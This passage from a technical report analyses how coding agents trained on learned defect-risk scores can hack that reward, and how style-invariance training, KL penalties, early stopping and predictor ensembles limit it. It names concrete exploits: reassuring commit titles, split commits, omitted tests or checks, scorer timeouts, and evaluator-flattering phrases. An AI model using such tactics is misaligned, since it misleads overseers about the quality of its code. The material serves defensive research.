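A predictor can also learn to ignore style. For each change x in the training data, the designer creates a version x′ with different names, comments and wording but the same behaviour, and trains the predictor to score both alike. One way to do this is to add a penalty to its training loss:

loss = prediction error + μ (s(x) − s(x′))²

Here s is the predicted log-odds of a defect, and μ sets how strongly training penalizes a difference in s between the two versions. If μ is too low, the predictor keeps using style, but if it is too high, the predictor may discard useful information to make the scores match.

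Risse and Böhme tested a simpler version, training predictors on edited code with the original labels. When the training and test data had the same kind of edit, this recovered 69.0 percent of the lost accuracy on one data set and 66.2 percent of the lost F1 on the other. When the kinds differed, the losses grew by about 30 and 78 percent. The predictors had learned to handle particular edits, but not to ignore style in general.

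This is a serious weakness in a reward, because the agent can switch to any kind of edit the pairs left out. The designer would have to collect the agent's attempts during training, find the new stylistic habits, create pairs for them and retrain the predictor, perhaps many times. Each retraining also changes the reward, so scores from before and after it are not comparable.

The designer should also add pairs with the same style but different behaviour, such as the null-pointer fix and its reversal, or a vulnerable function and its patch. Without such pairs, a predictor could keep the penalty low by giving almost everything the same score.

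### Measuring the influence of style before training

A designer can estimate how much of the reward depends on style before choosing a remedy. The designer has another model rewrite the title, test plan, comments and formatting of an attempt, perhaps ten times, and runs the tests to check that the code still behaves the same. The designer then compares how much the risk score varies among these rewrites with how much it varies among different attempts at the same task.

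Suppose the log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.2 among the rewrites and 0.3 among the attempts. If the rewrites vary in style about as much as the attempts do, and style varies independently of substance, then style accounts for about (0.2/0.3)² = 44 percent of the variance in the log-odds from which GRPO computes advantages. A style error of 0.2 could be tolerable in a gate that compares very different changes, but here it would be a large part of the training signal.

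The test will probably understate the problem because ordinary rewrites are not chosen to lower the score. The designer should therefore repeat it during training on the agent's latest attempts, and also replace the wording of those attempts with wording from attempts made before training began. If the replacement returns the risk scores to their original levels while the code's test results stay the same, the agent has been learning to write reassuring text.

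## How far to optimize, and what a KL penalty does

A reward with exploitable errors can still improve an agent early in training, when much of the increase in reward usually comes from better work. Later, more of the increase comes from exploiting the reward's errors, and at some point the true reward can start to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. Researchers call this reward overoptimization. Someone who trains an agent on a risk score needs to know roughly when it begins and whether a penalty on moving away from the starting policy can prevent it.

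### Gold and proxy reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models that follow instructions. Asking people to judge answers throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, each pair written for the same prompt. They used these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers were improving.

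They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy stays the same but writes n answers, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself changes. To put both on one scale, they used the KL divergence between the new policy π and the starting policy π₀:

KL(π‖π₀) = E[ln(π(y) / π₀(y))]

The average is over answers y written by the new policy. The KL divergence is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that used to be rare. For best-of-n, the standard formula is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

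With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for √KL and setting the starting policy's gold score to zero, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both must be fitted separately for each method and proxy. The best-of-n curve came from data up to n = 1,000 and correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

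### Where the gold score peaks

The curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd. For reinforcement learning it is α − β ln d − β, which is zero when ln d = α/β − 1.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | βe^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

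With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4 for a reinforcement learning run, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5, or about 20 nats. It falls to 0.79 at 100 nats and is back to zero at 148 nats. The policy is then no better than before training, although its proxy score is higher than ever.

Under this formula, the gold score at c times the peak distance is c(1 − ln c) times its maximum, whatever α and β are. Stopping at half the peak distance keeps 85 percent of the maximum gain, while going to twice the peak distance leaves 61 percent. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. If the peak is at an unknown step, stopping too early therefore loses less of the gain than stopping too late by the same factor.

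Better proxies can withstand more optimization. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, although the larger policy gained less. This comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. Today's coding agents are far more capable, so the result may not hold for them.

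Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the noise is normally distributed and independent of a normally distributed gold score, each point of proxy score above the average is worth

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

points of gold score. With equal variances that is half a point, which is disappointing but never negative. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart effects, where the policy reaches answers unlike those the proxy trained on.

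### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for the best gain that a given data set can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p (here p has nothing to do with defect risk). The designer has M comparisons between pairs of responses and lets the policy move at most K nats from its starting point. The average gain in true reward is then at most

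σ√(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The two parts of the minimum have separate proofs. A policy within K nats of one that ignores the rewards can gain at most σ√(2K), even with perfect information. The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of these. The best of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean, and here m is at most about 2pM.

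Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes within a constant factor of the bound. They advise letting K grow in line with ln(pM), because a smaller K leaves some of the useful information in the data unused and a larger one risks overoptimization.

The amount of optimization allowed therefore grows slowly with the amount of data. With p = 0.01 and M = 10,000, the data term is ln 201 ≈ 5.3 nats and the gain is at most 3.3σ. Ten times as much data raises the term by ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, to 7.6, and the maximum gain to 3.9σ.

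The test of this rule used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It measured the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with each proxy, for n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxies, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, while √M explained 80.3 percent and M explained 57.1 percent. A curve in ln M explained almost as much, 99.0 percent, but did significantly worse for the larger proxies. The pattern also held in a test with noisy labels, where about a third of the verdicts were flipped.

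The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates KL-penalized training. Neither method trains a policy, so it is still unknown whether the same rule gives the right budget for reinforcement learning.

### Why the numbers don't carry over to defect scores

A defect-risk score is also a model learned from limited data, so the same rise and fall seems likely. But it differs from these proxies in ways that make the peak harder to predict and detect.

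Gao's proxies were trained on the policy's own answers, so the answers they scored when optimization began were similar to their training data. A risk predictor is trained on commits by people. Coding agents often change more than twice as many lines as the developer did, so even an agent's first attempts may be unlike the predictor's training data. KL doesn't capture this difference because it measures distance from the starting policy, not from human commits. The true reward could fall from the first step. It could also rise if training makes the agent's changes more like human ones and the predictor becomes more accurate for a while.

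Another difference is that a defect label describes a single commit, whereas a preference pair compares answers to the same prompt, as GRPO does. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) extracted preference pairs from merged GitHub commits as part of a collection of more than 350,000 pairs of code samples. A team could similarly pair the code before a bug fix with the code after it, but this would teach the predictor about known bugs and not about the commits that introduced them.

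Because defects are rare, a large number of commits can be a misleading guide to how much optimization a predictor can take. At Meta, one diff in 430 caused a SEV. If those diffs carry most of the information, a budget based on them alone would be smaller by ln 430 ≈ 6.1 nats, though the analogy is loose because the bound counts comparisons rather than diffs. The SEVs in Meta's training data also took 17 months to accumulate in one organization. At that rate, collecting ten times as many would take 14 years and add another 2.3 nats.

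Gao and colleagues could see when the gold score began to fall because their gold model could score any answer immediately. Real defects take months to appear, so the designer sees the proxy reward rise long before learning whether anything improved.

It also limits the most natural remedy, which is to retrain the reward model on the policy's latest output. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model each time, the fitted curve gives

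k × (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The extra gain is βd ln k. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up, and they expect the formula to fail when k is large. For chat answers, people can supply the new ratings that each round needs in days. For defects, four rounds would mean at least three waits for labels, or nine months if each wait is 90 days. The team would also have to merge the agent's changes to get any labels.

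### Experiments with learned rewards for code

The few experiments with learned rewards for code fit the general picture.

In their work on SWE-RM, the learned score that predicts whether an attempt resolves an issue, Shum and colleagues saw signs of overoptimization without training the agent. They used scorers to pick the best of up to 32 attempts, which corresponds to 2.5 nats. Scorers trained on more than 20,000 attempts generally did better with more candidates. Some trained on fewer than 5,000 did worse, because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong attempt that they scored too highly.

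In reinforcement learning, an agent trained on the learned score alone improved faster at first than one trained on tests alone, but made weaker progress later, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in the score. They also evaluated the trained agents on four other benchmarks:

| Reward during training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
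|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and learned score | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Learned score alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated learned score | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

A good learned score was about as useful as tests, while a bad one did great damage. The bad scorer was trained on 5,000 attempts, all by a different model from the agent being trained, and the good one on about 100,000 attempts by several models. Like the bad scorer, a predictor trained on human commits learns only from code that the agent didn't write. But the two scorers also differed in the amount and mix of their data, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered most.

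The closest match to a defect-risk reward is a detector of security vulnerabilities. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, trained an 8-billion-parameter detector on known vulnerable and patched code, then used it to train code models with GRPO. They expected gaming, since empty code has no vulnerabilities. Their reward therefore has four parts besides a point for correct formatting:

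- Vulnerability: 2 if the detector finds the code safe, otherwise 0.
- Length: 1 if the number of lines is between 30 percent below and 50 percent above that of the starting model's answer, −0.5 if it is 30 to 50 percent below, and −2 otherwise.
- Structure: a similarity s between 0 and 1, which compares the code's syntax tree with that of the starting model's answer.
- Interaction: vulnerability × length × (1 + s). The structure score counts only through this term.

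Safe code with the same structure as the starting model's answer gets 1 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 8. Unsafe code of similar length gets 2. Empty code in the right format gets 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3, so deleting everything scores lower than leaving the vulnerability in place.

Training raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder's average share of safe answers on two benchmarks from 47.6 to 54.0 percent, while its score for working code fell from 57.3 to 56.3. The benchmarks use their own security checks, so the model had learned more than how to fool the detector. This is the best available evidence that a learned fault detector can work as a reward.

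The guards were important. Removing the length reward lowered the share of safe answers by 5.7 points, almost as much as removing the vulnerability reward itself. Removing the structure reward raised that share by 2 points but lowered the score for working code by 5.6 points. A combined measure of safety and working code was slightly higher without the structure reward, so how tightly to hold the model to its old answers depends on how much broken code the designer will accept.

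Wu and colleagues had some advantages that a defect-risk reward would lack. Their detector was given the type of vulnerability each task was likely to produce, which improved its accuracy. A vulnerability is also visible in the code, whereas many defects depend on how the rest of the system behaves.

Even an exact reward can do harm if it is too easy to satisfy. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward that depended only on whether the syntax was valid. It made little difference to two ordinary language models, but the share of problems that DiffuCoder solved on the HumanEval benchmark fell from 65.2 to 49.4 percent. DiffuCoder is a diffusion model, which refines a whole program in steps instead of writing it from left to right.

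### How a KL penalty works

The usual defence against reward errors is to charge the policy for moving away from a reference policy, normally the one it started as. Training then maximizes

E[R] − η KL(π‖π_ref)

where η sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the training program often spreads the penalty over the tokens of an attempt. Each token costs η times the difference between its log-probability under the new policy and under the reference. Tokens that the reference would also have chosen cost little, and surprising ones cost a lot.

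The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each attempt by e^(R/η) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For any two attempts, this gives

π(y₁)/π(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × e^((R₁ − R₂)/η)

*GARDO* (2025), which concerns diffusion models, points out that if two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, the proxy reward alone determines which one the trained model is more likely to produce, because the penalty contains no information about which is better. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the same point about training with automatic checkers, where a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

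### The price of an exploit

A KL penalty has a serious weakness when the reward is based on a defect-risk score, because many ways of lowering the score are ordinary habits, and making a habit more frequent can add little KL divergence. Suppose the starting policy splits its work into several commits in one of every 50 attempts at a task. The smallest change that makes it split every time is to keep the attempts that already do so, in their old proportions, and drop the rest. Each remaining attempt becomes 50 times as probable, so the KL divergence is ln 50 ≈ 3.9 nats per task, about the same as from picking the best of 135 attempts.

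| How often the starting policy does it | KL cost of always doing it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 tasks | 0.7 nats |
| 1 in 50 | 3.9 nats |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 nats |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 nats |

Partial exploitation requires even less KL divergence, with only 1.3 nats needed to go from splitting in one in 50 tasks to splitting in half of them. With a penalty of strength η, the trained policy splits about half the time if splitting raises the reward by 3.9η, and 98 percent of the time if it raises the reward by 8η.

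Bizarre code incurs a much larger KL penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, used an automated search to find strange token sequences that a chat reward model scores highly. The best one was so improbable that using it in 1 percent of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence while raising the average reward by only about 0.02. A KL penalty is therefore good at keeping out gibberish and other input that no developer would write, but much less useful against short titles, missing tests and skipped callers.

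A KL penalty also discourages good habits that are rare in the starting policy. If that policy checks every caller of a function in only one task out of 500, always doing so adds 6.2 nats of KL divergence. Under a limit of 4 nats, the agent could split every change but could not check every caller. The penalty is smaller for behaviour that is already fairly common, whether or not it prevents defects.

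Long attempts make the exploit hard to spot. If an agent writes 20,000 tokens per task, 3.9 nats is about 0.0002 nats per token. A harmless drift of 0.001 nats per token, such as a slight change in how the agent words its reasoning, adds up to 20 nats. A KL limit loose enough to let the agent learn anything would probably also allow splitting.

The common form of GRPO applies the KL penalty separately, after standardizing the rewards. When every attempt in a group passes the tests, standardizing cancels the weight on the risk score, so lowering that weight doesn't strengthen the penalty relative to the reward. To strengthen it, the designer has to increase the penalty coefficient η.

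### A KL penalty compared with early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested penalties of different strengths on a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL distance from the starting policy, a penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty acted much like stopping training early, so they left it out of their other experiments. They caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

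Shum and colleagues also trained their coding agents without a KL penalty, so leaving it out need not lead to collapse when the reward is good. If the penalty only determines where the policy stops, then choosing η is the same problem as choosing when to stop, and the designer still needs other evidence about where the true reward peaks.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues studied a case in which a KL penalty can fail completely. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−ct) for every positive c. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies get an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. When the heavy tail comes from the error, these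 policies may have no higher true reward than the starting policy.

For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and a policy raises that probability to 5/t. Attempts with errors above t now add at least 5 to the average reward. This change requires a KL divergence of about 0.07 nats when t = 1,000, but only about 0.00014 when t = 1,000,000. The penalty shrinks because larger errors can add the same amount to the average reward while occurring less often.

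A reward of 1 − p cannot have a heavy tail, because it always lies between 0 and 1, and Kwa and colleagues name bounded rewards as one way to prevent this failure. A log-odds reward has no upper limit, but that alone does not make it heavy-tailed, since a normal distribution has no limit either. In a logistic regression, the log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, so their tail depends on the features. Taking logarithms of sizes and counts, as Meta does, shortens the tail. It is harder to be sure about the tail with a neural predictor, and if rounding turns a tiny p into exactly zero, the log-odds become infinite. Setting a minimum of 0.0001 for p would cap the reward at 9.2.

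Heavy tails are probably not the main danger in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. Standardizing rewards within each group also limits the effect of an extreme reward, because the advantage of one attempt in a group of 16 can't exceed √15 ≈ 3.9. Methods that use raw rewards, or that don't divide by the standard deviation, such as Dr. GRPO, don't have this limit.

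A bounded reward also has drawbacks. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose clipped reward gives it no reason to avoid enormous losses. Outages may be similar, with a few that cost far more than all the others. Neither 1 − p nor log-odds reflects this, since both depend only on the chance of a defect, not its severity. To account for severity, a designer has to include it in the labels or weight the score by what the changed code could break.

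Ordinary overoptimization can still occur when the reward's errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if those errors are independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty lets the true reward grow without limit. They suggest that Gao's gold scores fell anyway because the errors were not independent. Errors in a risk score are unlikely to be independent either. If the score overrates changes that leave out a necessary check, the attempts with the largest errors are also among the worst.

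### Resetting the reference policy

One newer method tries to improve on a fixed penalty by resetting the reference during training, so that the penalty applies only to movement away from a recent version of the policy. In theory, this should be equivalent to using a smaller fixed penalty. Training to the optimum multiplies each attempt's probability by e^(R/η). Doing so k times, with a reset after each, multiplies it by e^(kR/η), the same as a single run with a penalty of η/k.

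*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) tested this. After 1,200 steps, the proxy reward was roughly in the same range with and without resets, as the theory predicts, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The paper concludes that the path of training matters as well as its end point. Its explanation is that some policies are on flatter parts of the reward, where a small change in the policy hardly changes the score, and that the proxy tends to be more accurate there. It therefore also proposes penalizing steep gradients directly.

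*Verifier Errors in RLVR* points out that the theory behind this link assumes continuous actions and a smoothly varying true reward. Code fits these assumptions poorly, since deleting one character can break a working program. Flatness may also not expose a habit like splitting, because once an agent splits every change, its risk score may be low and stable. Resets are easy to try, but they let the policy drift further from its original behaviour, which makes an independent check on quality more important.

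### Choosing when to stop

The most reliable way to decide when to stop training is to track a measure that the agent isn't trained on. A designer can save a checkpoint at regular intervals and run each one on a fixed set of tasks with hidden tests and human review. If the risk score keeps improving while results on the hidden tests get worse, training has gone too far, and the designer can return to an earlier checkpoint. When the results are too noisy to locate the peak, Gao's curve is a reason to choose the earlier of two plausible checkpoints.

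Hidden tests can miss the slow-to-appear defects that the score was meant to predict, so the designer should also record, before and during training, how often the agent splits its work, leaves callers unchanged, adds no tests or writes a one-line title. A rise from 2 to 60 percent of tasks in one of these habits is easy to see, even though it adds only 1.7 nats to a KL total that may be far larger. The designer can then read some of those attempts and fix the reward before continuing. This only works for habits somebody thought to count, but it needs no defect labels and takes minutes instead of months.

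## Combining several risk predictors

A KL penalty and early stopping limit how far an agent can exploit a predictor's errors, but the errors stay in the reward. Another defence is to score each attempt with several predictors, known together as an ensemble. If the predictors make different mistakes, an attempt that one of them wrongly rates as safe will get a higher risk score from the others.

### Three ways to combine the scores

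Suppose n predictors give a change the risk scores p₁ to pₙ. The designer can combine them into one risk in several ways and use 1 minus the result as the reward:

- Mean: (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n.
- Worst score: the highest of the n risks.
- Mean with a disagreement penalty: the mean plus c times the spread of the scores, where c is a weight the designer chooses.

Here are three made-up attempts at one task, all of which pass the tests. Three of the five predictors take the title as input. For the penalty, c is 1 and the spread is the standard deviation.

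| Attempt | Real risk | Five risk scores | Mean | Worst score | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful change | 0.05 | 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06 | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.056 |
| Risky change titled "fix typo" | 0.10 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.046 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| Shorter change that omits a necessary check | 0.10 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

The misleading title makes three of the five predictors underestimate the risk, so the mean rates the risky change slightly safer than the careful one. The other two rules rate the careful change safer. The missing check makes all five predictors underestimate the risk, so all three rules rate the change with the missing check safer than the careful one. The disagreement penalty hardly affects its score because the predictors agree.

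Both conservative rules depend on the scale of the scores. If the spread is the variance instead of the standard deviation, the misleading title adds only 0.0019 to the risk, and c has to exceed 2.1 before the careful change gets the better reward. The worst-score rule also fails if one predictor's scores are inflated, as Meta's are. That predictor's score would be the highest for almost every change, so the others would have little influence. The designer should first calibrate all the predictors on the same set of past commits.

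### What conservative combination gained

Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested these rules on chat answers in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models, fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model on the same data. The five differed only in the random seed, which set the output layer's starting weights and the order of the data. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25 percent of the training labels because human raters disagree at about that rate.

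In best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies achieved final gold scores about 30 percent higher than the average for single proxies. The advantage was about 75 percent when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, averaging the proxies' scores still led to overoptimization, but using the worst score or penalizing disagreement did not.

In reinforcement learning, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty, weighted at 0.01. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered its final gold score. Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five in most cases.

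The penalty helped by discouraging the policy from moving towards answers that some members rated much higher than others did. With noisy labels, the variance among the members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean alone, but only by about 20 percent with the penalty.

These results may be too optimistic for defect prediction because SZZ's errors, unlike randomly flipped labels, systematically understate the risk of leaving things out. Five predictors trained on SZZ labels would all learn that bias.

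A later test of the disagreement penalty was less favourable. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) used three smaller reward models so that the ensemble's total size was comparable to that of a single model. On a summarization task, the ensemble did worse than the single model with all four policies. For one of them, training with the ensemble produced a policy that beat human-written summaries 59.6 percent of the time, compared with 66.9 percent when it was trained with the single model. On AlpacaFarm, the chat data that Coste and colleagues had used, the ensemble did better with both policies. Several of the ensemble results come from a single run, but they suggest that a designer with a fixed computing budget may do better with one large predictor than with three small ones.

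### Why different pretraining helped more

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether it matters at which stage of training the members of an ensemble begin to differ. They pre-trained a T5 language model five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models (3 billion parameters) had an average accuracy of 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

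They then built ensembles of five. In some, the members came from different pretraining runs. In others, they shared one pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning. A larger reward model judged the results on the summarization task:

| Reward | Best of 64: wins against the starting policy (3-billion-parameter reward models) | Reinforcement learning: average score (770-million-parameter reward models) |
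|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 1.43 |
| Mean of five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 1.56 |
| Mean of five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 2.04 |

The second column comes from the runs where Eisenstein and colleagues used their weakest KL penalty, which makes overoptimization most likely. They attribute the difference to the members' shared pretraining run. Models fine-tuned from the same run begin with the same internal representation of text, so they tend to misjudge the same unusual answers. The rule for combining scores mattered less, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

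Some exploits worked on every member of the ensemble. When the policy was trained on helpfulness ratings, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50 percent, compared with 8 percent in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and contained longer passages copied from the original post. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members' scores differ mainly on borderline cases. Far from the training data, all the members can make the same wrong extrapolation, so similar scores are not evidence that the scores are right.

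When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, and ensembles of either kind helped little. This is the closest parallel to a defect-risk score, because a code change that does less is less likely to break something, much as a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

Using models from different developers may not be enough either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, rewarding it when an evaluator rated its answer correct. Accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 percent, then collapsed as the model learned to add phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the ratings of four evaluators from different model families made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse.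 They didn't try the worst-score rule, which might have done better, since they report that most but not all evaluators rated the bad answers correct.

In runs with a single evaluator, including the correct answer in 1 percent of its prompts largely prevented the collapse. For a coding agent, thorough hidden tests on a small share of tasks might therefore help more than another predictor, though checking a maths answer is far easier than confirming that code has no defects.

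### How correlation limits an ensemble

Suppose n predictors have errors with the same variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The variance of their mean error is

(1/n²)(nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²) = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding members shrinks only the second term. With ρ = 0.8 and five members, 84 percent of the variance remains:

| Correlation ρ | 2 members | 5 members | 20 members |
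|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 60% | 53% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 84% | 81% |

Two predictors with a correlation of 0.2 are therefore better than any number with a correlation of 0.8.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use this formula to analyse what happens when an agent searches for high scores. They treat each score as the sum of the attempt's true quality, an offset that is the same for every attempt at the task, and an error. The scores must be on a common scale, and the errors' tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution. If the attempt with the best mean score is chosen from K, its quality is on average at most

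2√(2v ln K)

below that of the best attempt, where v is the variance of the mean error if the errors are normal. With 16 attempts, the limit is 4.7σ for a single predictor and 4.3σ for five with a correlation of 0.8, so four extra predictors lower it by only 8 percent.

Their analysis also explains why a disagreement penalty misses shared errors. If the members have the same offsets, the expected variance among their scores is σ²(1 − ρ)(n − 1)/n, which is 0.16σ² in this example. The other 0.84σ² is the variance of the mean error, which neither the penalty nor any other calculation that uses only the scores can detect. If an attempt's true quality were one point lower and every member's error one point higher, all the scores would be the same.

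In simulations with 120 combinations of settings, the average quality loss never exceeded 12 percent of the bound, so the bound is very loose. It also covers only a limited number of attempts, not full reinforcement learning, in which the policy keeps changing.

In experiments with real reward models, ensembles had a modest advantage. In one, four models reduced the error variance only as much as 1.5 independent models would, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. In another, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems, and five reward models chose among them. The mean score picked a correct answer for 10.0 percent of the problems, compared with 7.5 percent for the best single model. The worst-score rule and the disagreement penalty each reached 10.8 percent, one more problem than the mean. Picking a correct answer whenever there was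 one would have reached 36.7 percent. No rule was clearly better than the mean, but the test was weak because only 3 percent of the answers were correct.

Adding more models to an ensemble can't remove a bias they share. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, consider reward models drawn at random from one training procedure. They prove that as the number of models n grows, the result of optimizing the ensemble's mean approaches the result of optimizing the procedure's average reward model, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If that average is biased towards short code changes, the agent learns the bias more consistently from a larger ensemble.

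### Why risk predictors may share their errors

Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between risk predictors' errors on attempts at the same task, so the value of 0.8 is only an illustration. There are good reasons to expect a high value:

- Most predictors use the size of the change, directly or through the length of the diff, so they tend to underrate the same short changes.
- Most public training data have SZZ labels, so they contain the same kinds of labelling error.
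- The training commits come from people, so every predictor has to extrapolate to the habits of coding agents.

Predictors from different teams can also have a common origin. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a risk score from Llama 3 70B, which was fine-tuned on past diffs, as Meta's iDiffLlama-13B was. Using different algorithms doesn't guarantee different predictions either. When *Understanding Software Defect Prediction* (2026) grouped 40 classifiers by how often their predictions differed, many variants behaved so similarly that one could represent several.

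Some evidence supports combining predictors. Bowes, Hall and Petrić (2015) compared four standard algorithms in *Different classifiers find different defects although with different level of consistency* and reached the conclusion in their title. *Bridging Expert Knowledge with Deep Learning Techniques for Just-In-Time Defect Prediction* (2024) found that a simple model with hand-made features and a neural network complement each other. But these comparisons used ordinary human-written code. Predictors that differ on such code can still all give wrongly low risk scores to an agent that learns to leave work out.

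### Meta's combined score

Meta has combined two very different predictors, but to improve accuracy rather than to prevent gaming. Abreu and colleagues added the language model's score to their logistic regression as a feature. They also suggest taking a weighted average of the two scores, with the weight chosen for the best precision and recall on past diffs.

Combining the predictors in a regression would give limited protection against an agent gaming the score. Between attempts that edit the same files, usually only the size features and the language model's score would differ. An agent that learned to lower the language model's score with a reassuring title would get the full benefit, because a regression has no rule for handling disagreement between predictors. The weights are also fitted to predict SEVs in human diffs, so they don't account for how easily an agent could manipulate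 each feature.

Another possible loophole is that the regression uses the average score when the language model gives none, for example because of a timeout. An agent with a risky change could benefit from making its diff so long that the model times out, though the size features would offset part of the gain. In training, it would be safer to treat a missing score as the worst possible one.

### Choosing members with different errors

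A fairly inaccurate predictor can still improve the combined score if its errors are independent of the others'. The mean of the five predictors with a correlation of 0.8 has an error variance of 0.84σ², and adding a sixth of the same kind lowers it only to 0.83σ². Adding a predictor with twice the error variance (2σ²) but no correlation with the others would instead lower it to 0.59σ², if the new predictor gets 30 percent of the weight.

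| Possible member | Shared error it could avoid | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Risk predictor without size features | Rating a change as safe because it is short | Same labels and human-written commits |
| Predictor trained on reverts | SZZ's failure to trace fixes that only add lines | Misses defects that developers fix without a revert |
| Static analysis, which searches code for known faulty patterns | Dependence on past labels and on wording | Misses faults outside its rules; the agent may learn to suppress warnings |
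| Hidden tests | Judging code by its appearance | Miss behaviour that nobody thought to test |
| Language model that reviews the change against the task | Overlooking work that the agent left out | Persuasive wording |

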